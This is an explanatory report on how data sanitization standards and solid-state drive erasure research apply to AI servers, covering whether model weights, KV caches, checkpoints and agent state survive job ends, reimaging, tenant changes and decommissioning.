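# Whether model weights and agent state can survive routine wipes of ML infrastructure

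## What do AI servers store, and what does a wipe do?

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic of machine learning and have their own fast memory. Companies use these servers to train AI models and to run them for users. Few servers stay on one task for long, because jobs end, machines fail and restart, cloud providers rent the same hardware to one customer after another, and after some years the owner sells or scraps it. At each of these points, someone assumes that the data from the previous use is gone. A wipe is supposed to remove that data, but the word covers half a dozen procedures that reach different parts of the machine. Whether the data is gone depends on what the server held, where it held it and which procedure the operator ran.

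### Where the data sits

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST numbered SP 800-239, divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone contains the servers and the fast networks that connect their accelerators. The data storage zone holds datasets and models on a mix of disks, file systems and object storage, which keeps each item as a labelled unit without folders. The access zone contains the gateway that receives users' requests, and administrators configure and monitor the data center from the management zone.

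A wipe usually acts on a single server in the computing zone. The table lists where that server's data can be. Its last column uses NVIDIA's published specification for the DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs.

| Storage place | Without power | Typical contents | In a DGX B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | loses its contents | model weights and caches in use | 2.3 TB (8 × 288 GB) |
| Main memory | loses its contents | running programs, overflow from the accelerators | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB |
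| Local drives | keep their contents | operating system, cached data, copies of models | 2 × 1.92 TB for booting, 8 × 3.84 TB for caches |
| Shared storage | keeps its contents | datasets, saved models, logs | none: it belongs to other machines |
| Firmware chips | keep their contents | start-up code and hardware settings | on the motherboard and the add-in cards |

Accelerator memory and main memory are both volatile. They store each bit as a small electric charge, which drains away unless the chip keeps refreshing it. While the power stays on, memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them, and a server can pass through several users without losing power.

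People most easily forget about firmware, the software in a device's own chips that runs beneath the operating system. Some firmware runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely. On the DGX B300, the BMC runs even when the server is on standby, so shutting down the server does not shut down the BMC.

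*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures that interrupt training by what data survives them. If a program crashes, the machine's main memory is intact and the job can restart from it. If the machine itself fails, its volatile memory is lost, but a copy in a neighbouring machine's memory survives. A power failure across a whole rack erases both copies, leaving only remote storage. Engineers use this list to design recovery systems, but someone planning a wipe can also use it to see what each event leaves behind.

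### What the data is, and how much of it there is

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Their total size is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each, so a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 140 GB. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) uses an accelerator with 80 GB of memory as an example, and operators would have to split this model across at least two of those. One GPU in a DGX B300 could hold two copies of it. A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 2 TB, which would nearly fill the memory of all eight GPUs in a DGX B300.

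A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the rest of the training state, which is larger than the weights themselves. Han and colleagues count 2 bytes per parameter for the working copy of the weights and 12 more for a high-precision master copy and the running statistics of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full snapshot of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 980 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 840 GB because it leaves out the working copy.

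Training teams save checkpoints frequently because large runs are often interrupted. Han and colleagues cite 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, or about one every three hours. In a large run, each accelerator writes its own portion of the checkpoint, called a shard, so a drive from one server may contain only part of a model and not a complete, usable copy.

The KV cache arises when a model runs. A language model reads text as tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and it needs them again for every later token. Keeping them in memory saves recomputing them. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, known as KV heads, and the head dimension is the length of each list. The size follows:

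KV cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Singh calculates this for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. A text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 33 GB. A server handling many conversations at once needs a separate cache for each, except for any opening text they share.

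Llama-3-70B has a relatively large cache. For Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model in which only 16 of the 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, *Minima-KV* (2026) gives 65,536 bytes per token, or half that if each number takes one byte. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares 15 model designs and finds that cache size for the same length of text varies by a factor of about 160, so the 33 GB figure is only an example. *Where Should the KV Cache Live?* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that move the cache out of accelerator memory to main memory and solid-state drives. Data on the drives survives a loss of power.

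Agent state is the most varied of the four. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and its state is whatever it keeps between steps or sessions, such as memory entries, files, logs, credentials and scheduled jobs. Most of this is text, which takes little space. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) assumes a personal assistant that handles 30,000 tokens a day. A year of that comes to about 49 MB as plain text. The KV cache for the same year would take 3.59 TB with a 70-billion-parameter model, about 73,000 times as much. This ratio does not depend on the assumed daily volume.

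These sizes affect how easily someone planning a wipe could overlook the data. There are few places where 140 GB of weights could go unnoticed, and a recovered copy with gaps may be of little use. A year of an assistant's conversations would take up only 1/78,000 of a single cache drive in the DGX B300, and would fit just as easily in a log or a backup.

### What each routine operation reaches

When a job ends, the operating system and the accelerator's driver reclaim its memory and make it available to the next job. Reclaiming memory does not in itself erase it, so the old bytes may remain until something overwrites them. Files on the local drives stay where the job left them unless the operator has arranged for their deletion.

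An accelerator reset restarts a chip without restarting the server, typically after a fault. According to AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems*, applications must then set up all their GPU state again, including memory allocations and loaded programs. When a fast link joins several GPUs, resetting one can interrupt the others. AMD describes what software can no longer use after a reset, but this does not guarantee that the chip's memory has been erased.

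A reboot ends every program on the machine and restarts the operating system, but leaves everything on the drives in place. The restarted system begins without the previous running state in main memory and on the accelerators, though a reboot doesn't necessarily cut the power to either.

Reimaging replaces the operating system and software with a clean standard copy. NVIDIA's *Reimaging the System*, the instructions for its DGX servers, describes an installer that erases the operating-system drives, including users' home directories. The standard menu choice also repartitions the data drives and puts a new file system on them. Another choice leaves the data drives alone, and NVIDIA suggests that people move any files they want to keep to those drives first. A reimaged server can therefore still hold 30 TB of its previous user's data.

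NVIDIA describes the standard choice as overwriting all data on the drives, but creating partitions and a file system normally writes to only a small part of a drive. Old data may therefore remain on the flash chips even if the new operating system doesn't list it. Reimaging also keeps the data drives' encryption settings, so it is no substitute for a cryptographic erase, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key. The installer updates the firmware on the network cards and leaves other firmware unchanged.

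A change of tenant happens when a cloud provider gives the hardware to another customer. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a customer's virtual server (an "instance") may use drives inside the host machine. According to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, rebooting the instance leaves the data on those drives, but stopping, hibernating or terminating it triggers a cryptographic erase of every block. The encryption keys are specific to each customer and each volume. AWS states that the keys exist only inside a hardware module on the machine, and that the module destroys them when the instance stops or terminates.

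According to AWS's *How instance termination works*, termination erases main memory and local volumes, but the "Delete on termination" setting determines whether each network volume, which is part of shared storage, is also deleted. A customer who ends an instance may therefore lose the local data permanently but keep a full copy on a network volume, perhaps without having thought about it.

When hardware is taken out of service, the loss of power eventually erases volatile memory, but the drives need separate treatment. NIST calls the methods clear, purge and destroy, in rising order of the recovery effort they resist. The inventory has to be complete for this to work. Network switches, for instance, can have their own solid-state drives, which a checklist that covers only servers would miss. NVIDIA provides a separate command for erasing the drives in its InfiniBand switches.

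The table lists what each operation is meant to affect, based on these vendors' accounts and on how operating systems normally work. The entries for accelerator memory in particular don't show whether the old bytes are still there.

| Operation | Accelerator memory | Main memory | Local drives | Shared storage | Firmware chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job ends | the job's share | the job's share | temporary files at most | no | no |
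| Accelerator reset | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Reboot | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Reimaging | yes, through the reboot | yes, through the reboot | system drives; data drives by choice | no | network cards only, on a DGX |
| Change of tenant | yes | yes | yes | depends on settings | depends on the provider |
| Decommissioning | yes | yes | yes | only if it retires too | yes, if the checklist includes it |

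The shared-storage column has no plain "yes", and the firmware column has only a conditional one, at the end of the machine's life.

### Traces, readable data and running code

Suppose that a wipe leaves something behind. What that means for the operator depends on which of three outcomes it is.

The mildest failure is a recoverable trace. The next user of the machine would not see this data, but a specialist could extract it with suitable tools, time and usually physical access to the part. A more serious failure is data that the next user can read through the machine's ordinary interfaces, without a laboratory. Guo and Tomlinson give an example from accelerators, where improperly cleared memory may expose remnants of sensitive data from one task to the next tenant.

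The third outcome is code that runs again after the wipe, which is called persistence in computer security. Guo and Tomlinson point to firmware. Malicious firmware changes can outlast a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk, because the machine runs its firmware every time it starts.

Recoverable data on a drive's discarded blocks cannot restart a system by itself, however much of it there is. For the data to become a running program, enough of it must be intact, something must find it and load it into memory, and something must then start it, at boot or on a schedule. A wipe that leaves a trace has usually prevented more than one of these steps. The new operating system has no record that the old file existed and no instruction to open it.

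Model weights are a long list of numbers, not a program. They do nothing until separate software loads them onto an accelerator and runs the model's computation. Recovering 140 GB of them would be a serious breach of confidentiality, but the server would still boot into its clean system and run nothing of the old model. A KV cache depends on even more. According to Kfir and Kfir, reusing a saved cache requires the same weights, the same preceding tokens in the same positions, the same numerical settings, and the cache itself exactly as the model wrote it. If any of these is different, their design discards the cache and goes back to the text.

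Running code also doesn't imply that traces remain. Altered firmware can contain none of the previous user's data, and it can sit in a server whose drives the operator has completely erased. Persistence depends on whether the machine runs the code when it starts. Agent state falls between leftover data and running code. A memory entry or a scheduled job is only text while it is on a drive, but a live agent service that reads it back will act on it, and that service may be on another machine.

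An operator can deal with traces by using a better erasure method or destroying the encryption key. Clearing memory and storage before the handover keeps the next tenant from reading leftover data. To keep code from running again, the operator has to check the firmware and everything else that can start a program, including outside services that will reconnect to the machine once it is back.

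## What do sanitization standards promise?

NIST first published a guide to wiping storage media in 2006, and companies that sell or buy erasure services have used it as a benchmark ever since. Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote the current version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2), which NIST published on September 26, 2025. NIST writes these guidelines for US federal agencies, and private companies, which own most AI servers, can choose whether to follow them.

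NIST's glossary defines *sanitization* as making access to the target data on a medium "infeasible for a given level of effort". The target data is whatever the owner wants gone, often everything on the medium. Some other NIST publications use a stricter definition that requires recovery to be impossible. Because Revision 2 uses the effort-based definition, a claim that a drive is sanitized is incomplete unless it states how much recovery effort the sanitization would withstand.

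In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a range from someone at a keyboard with no special tools or knowledge to a party, such as a foreign government, with the most advanced laboratory techniques available.

### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's three methods differ in the attacker they are meant to stop and in what is left of the medium afterwards.

| Method | Typical technique | Recovery it should resist | Can someone reuse the medium? |
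|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | overwriting with ordinary write commands, or a factory reset | simple attempts through the user's own interface | yes |
| Purge | dedicated erase commands, including cryptographic erase | state-of-the-art laboratory work | usually |
| Destroy | melting or burning | state-of-the-art laboratory work | no |

NIST's glossary entry for *clear* limits the method to "user-addressable storage locations", the parts of a drive that a computer can read and write with ordinary commands. Clearing should protect data against simple, non-invasive recovery by someone with the same interface as the user. The definition in NIST (2015), a summary of the previous revision, doesn't mention the interface. The new wording narrows the assumed attacker to the next user of the machine, with that user's access.

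A device can meet this definition with the old data still on it. Some simple phones and office machines offer no way to overwrite their storage, only a factory reset that deletes the pointers to the files. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard accept such a reset as a clear, as long as the device's interface doesn't help anyone recover the old data.

Overwriting is stronger than that for the storage it reaches. According to the draft, it will probably hinder even laboratory recovery in most cases. But it can miss data because many drives contain more physical storage than the user can address, a practice known as overprovisioning. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB in total and 900 GB available, where user data can end up anywhere in the 1,024 GB. If a 3.84 TB cache drive in a DGX B300 had spare storage in the same proportion, it would have about 530 GB that ordinary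 writes could not directly address, nearly four times the size of a 70-billion-parameter model's weights.

Organizations used to overwrite storage several times because they doubted that one pass was enough. Some followed a US Defense Department manual that prescribed several passes with fixed patterns, and Chandramouli and Hibbard mention procedures with as many as 39. In the draft, they advise against extra passes because these add very little protection. Extra passes use the same ordinary write commands, so they don't guarantee that data is erased from storage those commands can't address.

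Purge is meant to protect data from an attacker with a laboratory. The operator sends the drive a dedicated command, and the drive's controller, which manages the spare storage, does the erasing. The controller may overwrite everything, reset the flash cells in bulk (a "block erase") or destroy an encryption key. The owner has to trust the manufacturer to have built the command properly, a concern that researchers' tests of erase commands have borne out. NIST still recommends purge over clear "when possible", according to the final text as quoted in Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure-software company Blancco.

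Chandramouli and Hibbard note in the draft that most devices support some form of clear, but not all have a reliable purge. For moderately confidential data, they allow the owner to settle for clear and accept that someone with time and skill may retrieve some of the data.

Degaussing, which scrambles magnetic media with a strong magnetic field, used to be a standard way to purge hard disks. It doesn't erase the flash drives in most AI servers, because they don't store data magnetically. Degaussing a solid-state drive may break the drive but leave the data on its chips. NIST's draft left open whether degaussing could count as destruction, but according to Connolly, the final text rules that out for now.

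A storage medium counts as destroyed only if it is unusable and a laboratory can't recover its data. A broken drive may meet only the first condition. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of shooting a hole through a drive in an emergency, which can leave the rest of it readable. They also warn against shredding and pulverizing for anything but the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense. According to the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA), the IEEE 2883 standard for sanitizing storage no longer approves either technique, since a 2 mm square of a disk platter can hold a large amount of recoverable data. The standard still accepts melting and incineration.

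The owner chooses among the three methods based on how confidential the data is, whether anyone will reuse the medium and whether it will leave the organization's control. According to Connolly's summary of the final text, NIST advises purging media that stay inside the organization, however sensitive the data is. Purging may also be enough for media that leave with data of low or moderate sensitivity, but media that leave with highly sensitive data should be destroyed. A company that classifies its model weights as highly sensitive would therefore have to give up the resale value of its drives.

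### Erasing data by destroying a key

Cryptographic erase is the purge technique that matters most for AI servers, since it is fast and works on storage that the owner can't physically reach. On a self-encrypting drive it works as follows:

1. The drive holds a random number, the media encryption key.
2. It encrypts everything it writes with this key and decrypts it again when the computer reads it. The user notices nothing and cannot switch the encryption off.
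3. Often a second key encrypts the first one, so that the drive never stores the media encryption key in readable form.
4. When the operator orders an erase, the drive destroys the media encryption key or the key that protects it.
5. The encrypted data is still on the chips, but without the key nobody can decrypt it.

The draft's definition named only these two kinds of key. The final version allows the operator to destroy "one or more keys" that keep the data confidential, as NIST's glossary entry for *CE* shows. Under NIST's glossary entry for *zeroization*, destroying a key means that nobody can recover any information about its value afterwards.

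Chandramouli and Hibbard say a cryptographic erase takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting one 3.84 TB cache drive at an assumed 4 GB per second would take 16 minutes. Cryptographic erase also avoids the main weakness of overwriting, which is that it can miss old copies in the drive's spare storage. Those copies are encrypted with the same key as everything else, so they become unreadable at the same moment.

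All of this depends on three conditions, and an operator can easily fail any of them without noticing.

The first is that encryption was on before the sensitive data arrived. If someone stored a model on a drive and enabled encryption a month later, unencrypted remnants of the model may still be in blocks that the drive has set aside, and destroying the key does not affect them. The draft advises owners not to rely on cryptographic erase in this case, or when they don't know the drive's history, which is true of much second-hand equipment.

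The key must also be strong. An attacker who has the encrypted data can guess the key or look for a flaw in the encryption method, so the protection is only as good as the weaker of the two. According to the erasure-software company BitRaser, the final text requires a strength of at least 128 bits. That allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. This assumes that the key is random, because a key that someone can work out from a drive's serial number gives no protection, however long it is.

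Since the encrypted data stays on the medium, someone could also copy it and wait for better methods of attack. Connolly reports that the final text includes a warning about this for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, and that it lists quantum computing among the possible threats. This probably matters more for users' conversations than for model weights, because weights lose much of their commercial value when better models come out, while a person's medical history is still sensitive after ten years.

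Finally, every copy of the key must be destroyed. Companies back up keys so that they don't lose data to a fault, and some deposit copies with a third party (escrow). Any such copy can undo the erase, and so can a second protective key. For example, if two administrators each have a password that unlocks a separate encrypted copy of the media encryption key, destroying one copy locks out one administrator, but the other can still read the data.

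Chandramouli and Hibbard are particularly wary of encryption that runs as ordinary software on the computer, because such programs typically keep their keys in the file system or elsewhere on the same medium. They recommend combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the owner is confident about where every copy of the keys is. They still consider it useful for a lost phone, where a quick remote wipe is far better than nothing.

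This advice reverses when a drive fails. A drive that no longer responds can't carry out a purge command, so the owner may have to destroy it. If the manufacturer wants it back under warranty, it leaves the owner's control with its contents intact, and the owner can't erase a key that existed only inside it. Storing the encryption key elsewhere gives the owner one more thing to track in normal use, but destroying that key would still make the data unreadable after the drive fails.

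### Why cloud customers may have no other purge

A customer who rents cloud storage sees a virtual disk, but the provider's software decides which physical drives hold the data and may keep several copies or move them. If the customer overwrites the virtual disk, the new data may go to different chips from the old. The customer also can't send an erase command to the physical drives or physically destroy them. Chandramouli and Hibbard write in the draft that cryptographic erase may be the only viable way to purge such storage, and that destroy doesn't apply. Cryptographic erase destroys the encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies the customer doesn't know about.

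A cloud provider may store several customers' data on one physical drive, and dedicated erase commands usually act on the entire drive. Using one when a single customer left would therefore wipe the other customers' data too. A separate encryption key for each customer, as on AWS's local drives, lets the provider erase one customer's data and leave the rest.

Erasing only part of a medium is less certain than erasing all of it, because software may have moved some of the data outside the area the key covers. The draft therefore favors erasing the whole device whenever that is practical. AI agents can also leave data where destroying a key does not erase it. In a test of agent memory in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), destroying the keys removed the deleted records from storage but not the summaries a model had already written from them.

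Waiting until an account is closed to think about erasure may be too late, because the data has to be encrypted before it is stored. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise organizations to find out what purge options a cloud service offers before putting sensitive data on it. More detailed guidance is being developed in P2883.2, a recommended practice for virtual and cloud storage that SNIA lists among the companions to IEEE 2883. The P marks a project that IEEE has not yet approved as a standard.

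### What changed from the 2014 version

The 2014 version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* included tables of erasure instructions for different types of device, which the 2025 version omits. In announcing the new version, NIST explained that its focus had moved from hands-on decisions about individual devices to an organization-wide program for keeping data confidential. Under such a program, the organization sets a minimum sanitization method for each level of data sensitivity, assigns responsibilities and keeps a record of each medium sanitized.

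For techniques other than cryptographic erase, NIST now refers readers to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or a standard that the organization doing the sanitizing has approved. Connolly quotes the final text's reason, which is that techniques need regular updates as storage technology evolves. Referring readers elsewhere is sensible, given that eleven years passed between the last two versions of NIST's guide, but it makes compliance harder to interpret. A company that advertises erasure "to NIST 800-88" tells its customers very little about which command it sends to the drive. They would also need to ask whether it used clear or purge, and which edition of which technical standard it followed.

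NIST also lists trust in the vendor's implementation among the main revisions. This trust matters for both clear and purge, because the owner can't see inside the drive and may have only its status report to rely on. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest that organizations decide in advance what kind of assurance they want from a manufacturer, such as a guarantee, test results or a formal certification. Federal agencies that rely on cryptographic erase must use encryption modules validated under a separate government standard, FIPS 140. NIST has also separated verification, which checks whether the erase operation finished properly, from validation, which checks whether the data is gone.

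Fourth, NIST expanded its guidance on cryptographic erase. It gathered scattered passages into one section, widened the range of keys an operator may destroy, and clarified when a key may be kept outside the device.

### What the guide leaves to others

The guide is meant to keep stored data confidential, and it assumes that the owner knows where that data is. Chandramouli and Hibbard state this assumption in the draft. They place the work of locating the data outside the guide's scope, and add that an organization that skips it will probably lose control of some media.

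This is a large assumption for an AI server, which has many drives and copies in shared storage. Manufacturers can help by providing a "statement of volatility", which identifies the parts of a product that may hold sensitive data. Vendors fill these in differently, so the draft advises caution when comparing them. A complete set of sanitization certificates shows that staff processed every medium on the list, but not that the list included every drive.

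The draft counts volatile memory as a storage medium but advises most organizations to concentrate on media that keep their contents without power. That advice is reasonable for an office computer that someone switches off before giving it away, but less helpful for an AI server that changes hands with the power on.

A successful purge also doesn't show that a machine is free of unwanted code. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that a sanitized drive may be configured quite differently from one fresh from the factory, though people commonly assume the two are alike. The guide's methods target data and don't test whether the firmware in the drive, the motherboard or the BMC is what the manufacturer shipped. Purging itself relies on sound firmware, because the drive's firmware carries out the erase command and reports success.

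NIST covers firmware in a separate publication, SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018). It recommends that a machine protect its firmware from unauthorized changes, detect any that happen anyway and recover by restoring a sound copy. Unlike SP 800-88, which deals with data that someone could read, these guidelines deal with code that could run again.

NIST has no established security standard specifically for AI data centers. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, as Guo and Tomlinson note in their July 2026 draft. The draft analyzes how these facilities differ from older supercomputing systems, for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a parallel initiative. Guo and Tomlinson intend it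 as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write, and they call the security framework for the entire AI data center "an ongoing effort".

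## Does wiping a solid-state drive remove everything?

Wiping a solid-state drive does not always remove everything. How much remains depends mainly on which command the operator uses and whether the manufacturer implemented it properly. When researchers dismantled wiped drives, they found that two full overwrites had usually removed everything, but that attempts to erase a single file often left much of it on the chips. The drives' own erase commands were thorough on some models and did nothing on one.

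### Why flash keeps old copies

A flash chip stores data in pages and groups the pages into blocks. A page in a current chip typically holds 16 KB, and a block contains hundreds of pages (Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues, 2025, *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*). The drive can write one page at a time, but writing only turns 1s into 0s. To turn a 0 back into a 1, the drive must erase the whole block, including any pages still in use.

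Drives therefore don't change data in place. When a program saves a new version of a file, this happens:

1. The computer sends the new data to a numbered location, the logical address.
2. The drive's controller writes the data to a blank page somewhere else.
3. The controller updates an internal map so that the address now leads to the new page.
4. It marks the old page as invalid but leaves the contents there.
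5. When blank pages run short, it moves the valid pages out of a block and erases the block. Engineers call this garbage collection.

The old data survives until the controller erases the flash that holds it, which controllers put off because erasing takes time and wears out the flash. Garbage collection also makes extra copies because it moves data around. Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, wrote 1,000 small files to a drive, then searched its chips directly and found up to 16 outdated copies of some files.

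These copies can remain in the drive's spare capacity. The drive in NIST's example has 1,024 GB of flash but makes only 900 GB available to the user, so ordinary commands can't address the other 124 GB. That is about 14% more flash than the user sees, and the drives that Wei and colleagues tested had between 6% and 25% more. If all 1,024 GB contain old data and the operator overwrites the available 900 GB once, as much as 124 GB of old data could remain. A second pass needs blank pages, which the controller has to get by erasing outdated blocks, so the remainder should shrink quickly. But the controller doesn't have to use every block, and it may have retired some because of errors.

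This calculation also assumes the drive stores the new data at full size. Some drives compress data before writing it, and a pass of zeros compresses to almost nothing, so it could leave far more than 124 GB of old data untouched. Wei and colleagues suggest overwriting such drives with random data, which doesn't compress.

The drive's next user can't read these leftovers in the ordinary way, because the map no longer points to them. Someone would have to open the drive and read the chips directly, which is the only obstacle to recovering the data if the drive doesn't encrypt it. Wei and colleagues built a chip reader for about $1,000 and estimated that a simpler one would cost $200 and take only moderate skill to make.

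### What researchers found inside wiped drives

Wei and colleagues, mostly computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether erasure methods developed for magnetic disks also worked on flash. They wrote 88-byte patterns called "fingerprints", each containing a serial number and a checksum, to 12 drives. They filled a drive several times so that fingerprints also reached its hidden spare capacity. Then they wiped the drive, took it apart and read the chips through their pins, bypassing the controller. Any fingerprint they found was data that the wipe had missed.

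They began with the erase command that manufacturers build into drives. The results were uneven:

| Result of the built-in erase command | Drives |
|---|---|
| Erased the data reliably | 4 |
| Reported success, but all the data remained | 1 |
| Worked only if the firmware had recently been reset | 2 |
| Encrypted the data, so the researchers couldn't check | 1 |
| Didn't support the command | 4 |

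The drive that falsely reported success was the most worrying, because its old file system still opened normally and its next user could have read everything without a laboratory. The two unreliable drives erased only their first address when the command failed, but they reported the failure correctly, so an operator who read the message would have known to try something else. Results from twelve drives in 2011 don't show how often today's products fail. They do show that a manufacturer can ship an erase command that doesn't erase, and that a success message alone is weak evidence that the data is gone.

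The researchers also overwrote eight of the drives up to 20 times. Two passes were enough in most cases, but on one drive about 1 GB, or 1% of the data, remained after all 20. On another they ran a commercial program that follows a four-pass US military standard. It removed everything if the earlier data had been written sequentially, but left one fingerprint if it had been written in random order. Operators rarely know a drive's history in that much detail. The researchers also degaussed seven separate flash chips in a machine that can thoroughly erase modern hard disks, and all the data on the chips remained intact.

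A second overwrite pass helps on flash, but one drive still held 1 GB of data after 20 passes, which supports NIST's advice to purge a drive instead of adding more passes.

Erasing one file while the rest of the drive stayed in use was much less successful. Wei and colleagues tested 13 published procedures that overwrite a file and then delete it, and none worked every time. In their worst runs, the procedures left between 4% and 75% of the file's contents on the solid-state drives, although some runs left as little as 0.01%. Ordinary deletion left up to 91%. After deleting files and then overwriting the drive's free space 100 times, the team could still recover at least 79% of the deleted data.

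Operators of AI servers often want to erase only part of a drive, such as one customer's files or one model, while other people are using the drive. Secure-delete programs can't do this reliably. Using a separate encryption key for each customer or model works better, provided the operator sets it up before writing the data.

### Newer commands and the missing test

Drives now have better erase commands. *Is the Data Really Gone?* (2022), a SNIA presentation by Hands, Geldman and Hatfield, describes the Sanitize command in NVMe, a common interface for solid-state drives. Sanitize should make all user data unrecoverable, including data in caches and in unallocated and overprovisioned space. Not every drive supports all three of its purge techniques. The presentation's example, a Kioxia drive, supports only block erase.

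Older commands remain available alongside it, and an operator can easily pick the wrong one. Hands and colleagues classify both the command that Wei's team tested and NVMe's Format command as "simple overwrite", which counts as clear and may leave physical copies behind. They also warn that Trim, the command an operating system uses to mark data on a drive as no longer needed, is not sanitization.

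Outsiders still find it hard to check whether a manufacturer has implemented Sanitize correctly, because reading the drive back through its normal interface can't reach the spare capacity. Hands and colleagues conclude that proof requires third parties who can review the design and dismantle sample drives, which is essentially what Wei's team did.

No independent test of this kind on data center drives appears to be public. The nearest recent work covers other products, such as the USB flash drives studied in *In Search of Lost Data* (2025), partly in response to an earlier finding of old data on drives sold as new. Manufacturers and large cloud companies may well have tested data center drives privately, but a smaller operator can't see the results. Standards bodies haven't settled the matter either. *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, a January 2026 presentation by Chandramouli, Suhler and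 colleagues, lists what counts as proof of sanitization among the open questions. It also describes IEEE P3406, a standard in development that will set requirements for how drives implement purge.

### Erasing single pages in modern flash

Wei and colleagues proposed their own solution to the single-file problem, which they called scrubbing. Since flash can turn 1s into 0s without erasing a block, the controller could overwrite each outdated page with zeros and leave the rest of the block alone. Scrubbing caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell, but on many denser chips it damaged data in neighbouring pages.

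A flash cell stores data as a voltage, and the voltage after an overwrite can depend slightly on what the cell held before. Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage*, showed that someone who measures this voltage can recover scrubbed data partly or completely.

The other problem is that manufacturers now stack flash cells in many layers. Pages in the same layer share a control wire, so overwriting one disturbs the others. Buddhanoy and colleagues tested this on commercial chips from three vendors. Overwriting removed almost all of the target page but also disturbed valid data nearby, as the table shows. Floating-gate and charge-trap are the two main cell designs, and PULSE is the gentler overwriting method the team proposed.

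| Median share of wrong bits in neighbouring data | Floating-gate | Charge-trap |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per cell, full overwrite | over 0.93% | 0% |
| Three bits per cell, full overwrite | about 13% | about 5% |
| Three bits per cell, PULSE | under 0.57% | under 0.79% |

Standard error correction can't repair an error rate of 0.93%, so a full overwrite is impractical on three-bit chips, which many modern drives use. PULSE keeps errors in new three-bit blocks low enough for the drive to correct, but it erases less completely. The team reports only that it removes more than 90% of the unwanted data. Manufacturers would also have to build it into their controllers, because an operator can't send the necessary commands to the chips. None of this affects wiping a whole drive, where there is no neighbouring data to protect.

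Erasing a whole block is a much stronger method, and most drives' purge commands depend on it or on encryption. Even so, Buddhanoy (2026) reports recovering data after a block erase and proposes countermeasures in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University. The laboratory experiments used bare, artificially aged chips, mostly storing one bit per cell. These conditions are very different from those in which a drive's next user might find an old model. But a purge should resist state-of-the-art laboratory recovery, and the dissertation is a reason to doubt that a single block erase on a worn chip always does. If the remaining data is encrypted, an attacker would also need to recover the key.

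### When the drive's encryption is at fault

Encryption makes the hidden copies harmless as long as the key is safe. In their draft for NIST, Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that a self-encrypting drive can directly address where it stores its keys, which ordinary software may be unable to do. Operators can't easily see how well the manufacturer designed that part of the drive, and one study found that several manufacturers had designed it poorly.

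Meijer and van Gastel, in *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), analyzed the firmware of nine solid-state drives from three manufacturers that together produced about 60% of the drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They asked whether someone who had a locked drive, but no password, could read the data. Their verdicts were:

| Verdict | Models |
|---|---|
| Compromised | Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300; Samsung T3 and T5 |
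| Probably compromised | Sandisk X600 |
| Depends on the settings | Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO |
| Probably safe | Samsung 950 PRO |

The problem was how the drives protected their encryption keys, not the encryption algorithm. On several models, the password had no mathematical connection to the key. The drive compared the password with a stored value and, if they matched, used a key that it could have used without the password. Meijer and van Gastel partly blame the industry standard for these drives, which requires complicated features but gives no guidance on how to protect the keys.

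Most of these flaws matter when a drive leaves the building locked but not erased. They don't show that a cryptographic erase would have failed, and Meijer and van Gastel found no weakness in how the drives they could examine generated new random keys. One flaw in the 840 EVO does bear on erasure. The drive stored its key information in flash that was subject to wear leveling, which spreads writes across the chip so that no part wears out early. When a user set a password, the drive wrote a protected version of the key to a new place, and the old unprotected version could remain. The researchers rated the chance of recovering it as slight. If a drive's erase command relied on the same kind of storage, an old copy of the key might also survive a cryptographic erase and leave the data recoverable. According to Samsung, drives from the 850 EVO onward store this information at a fixed physical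 location.

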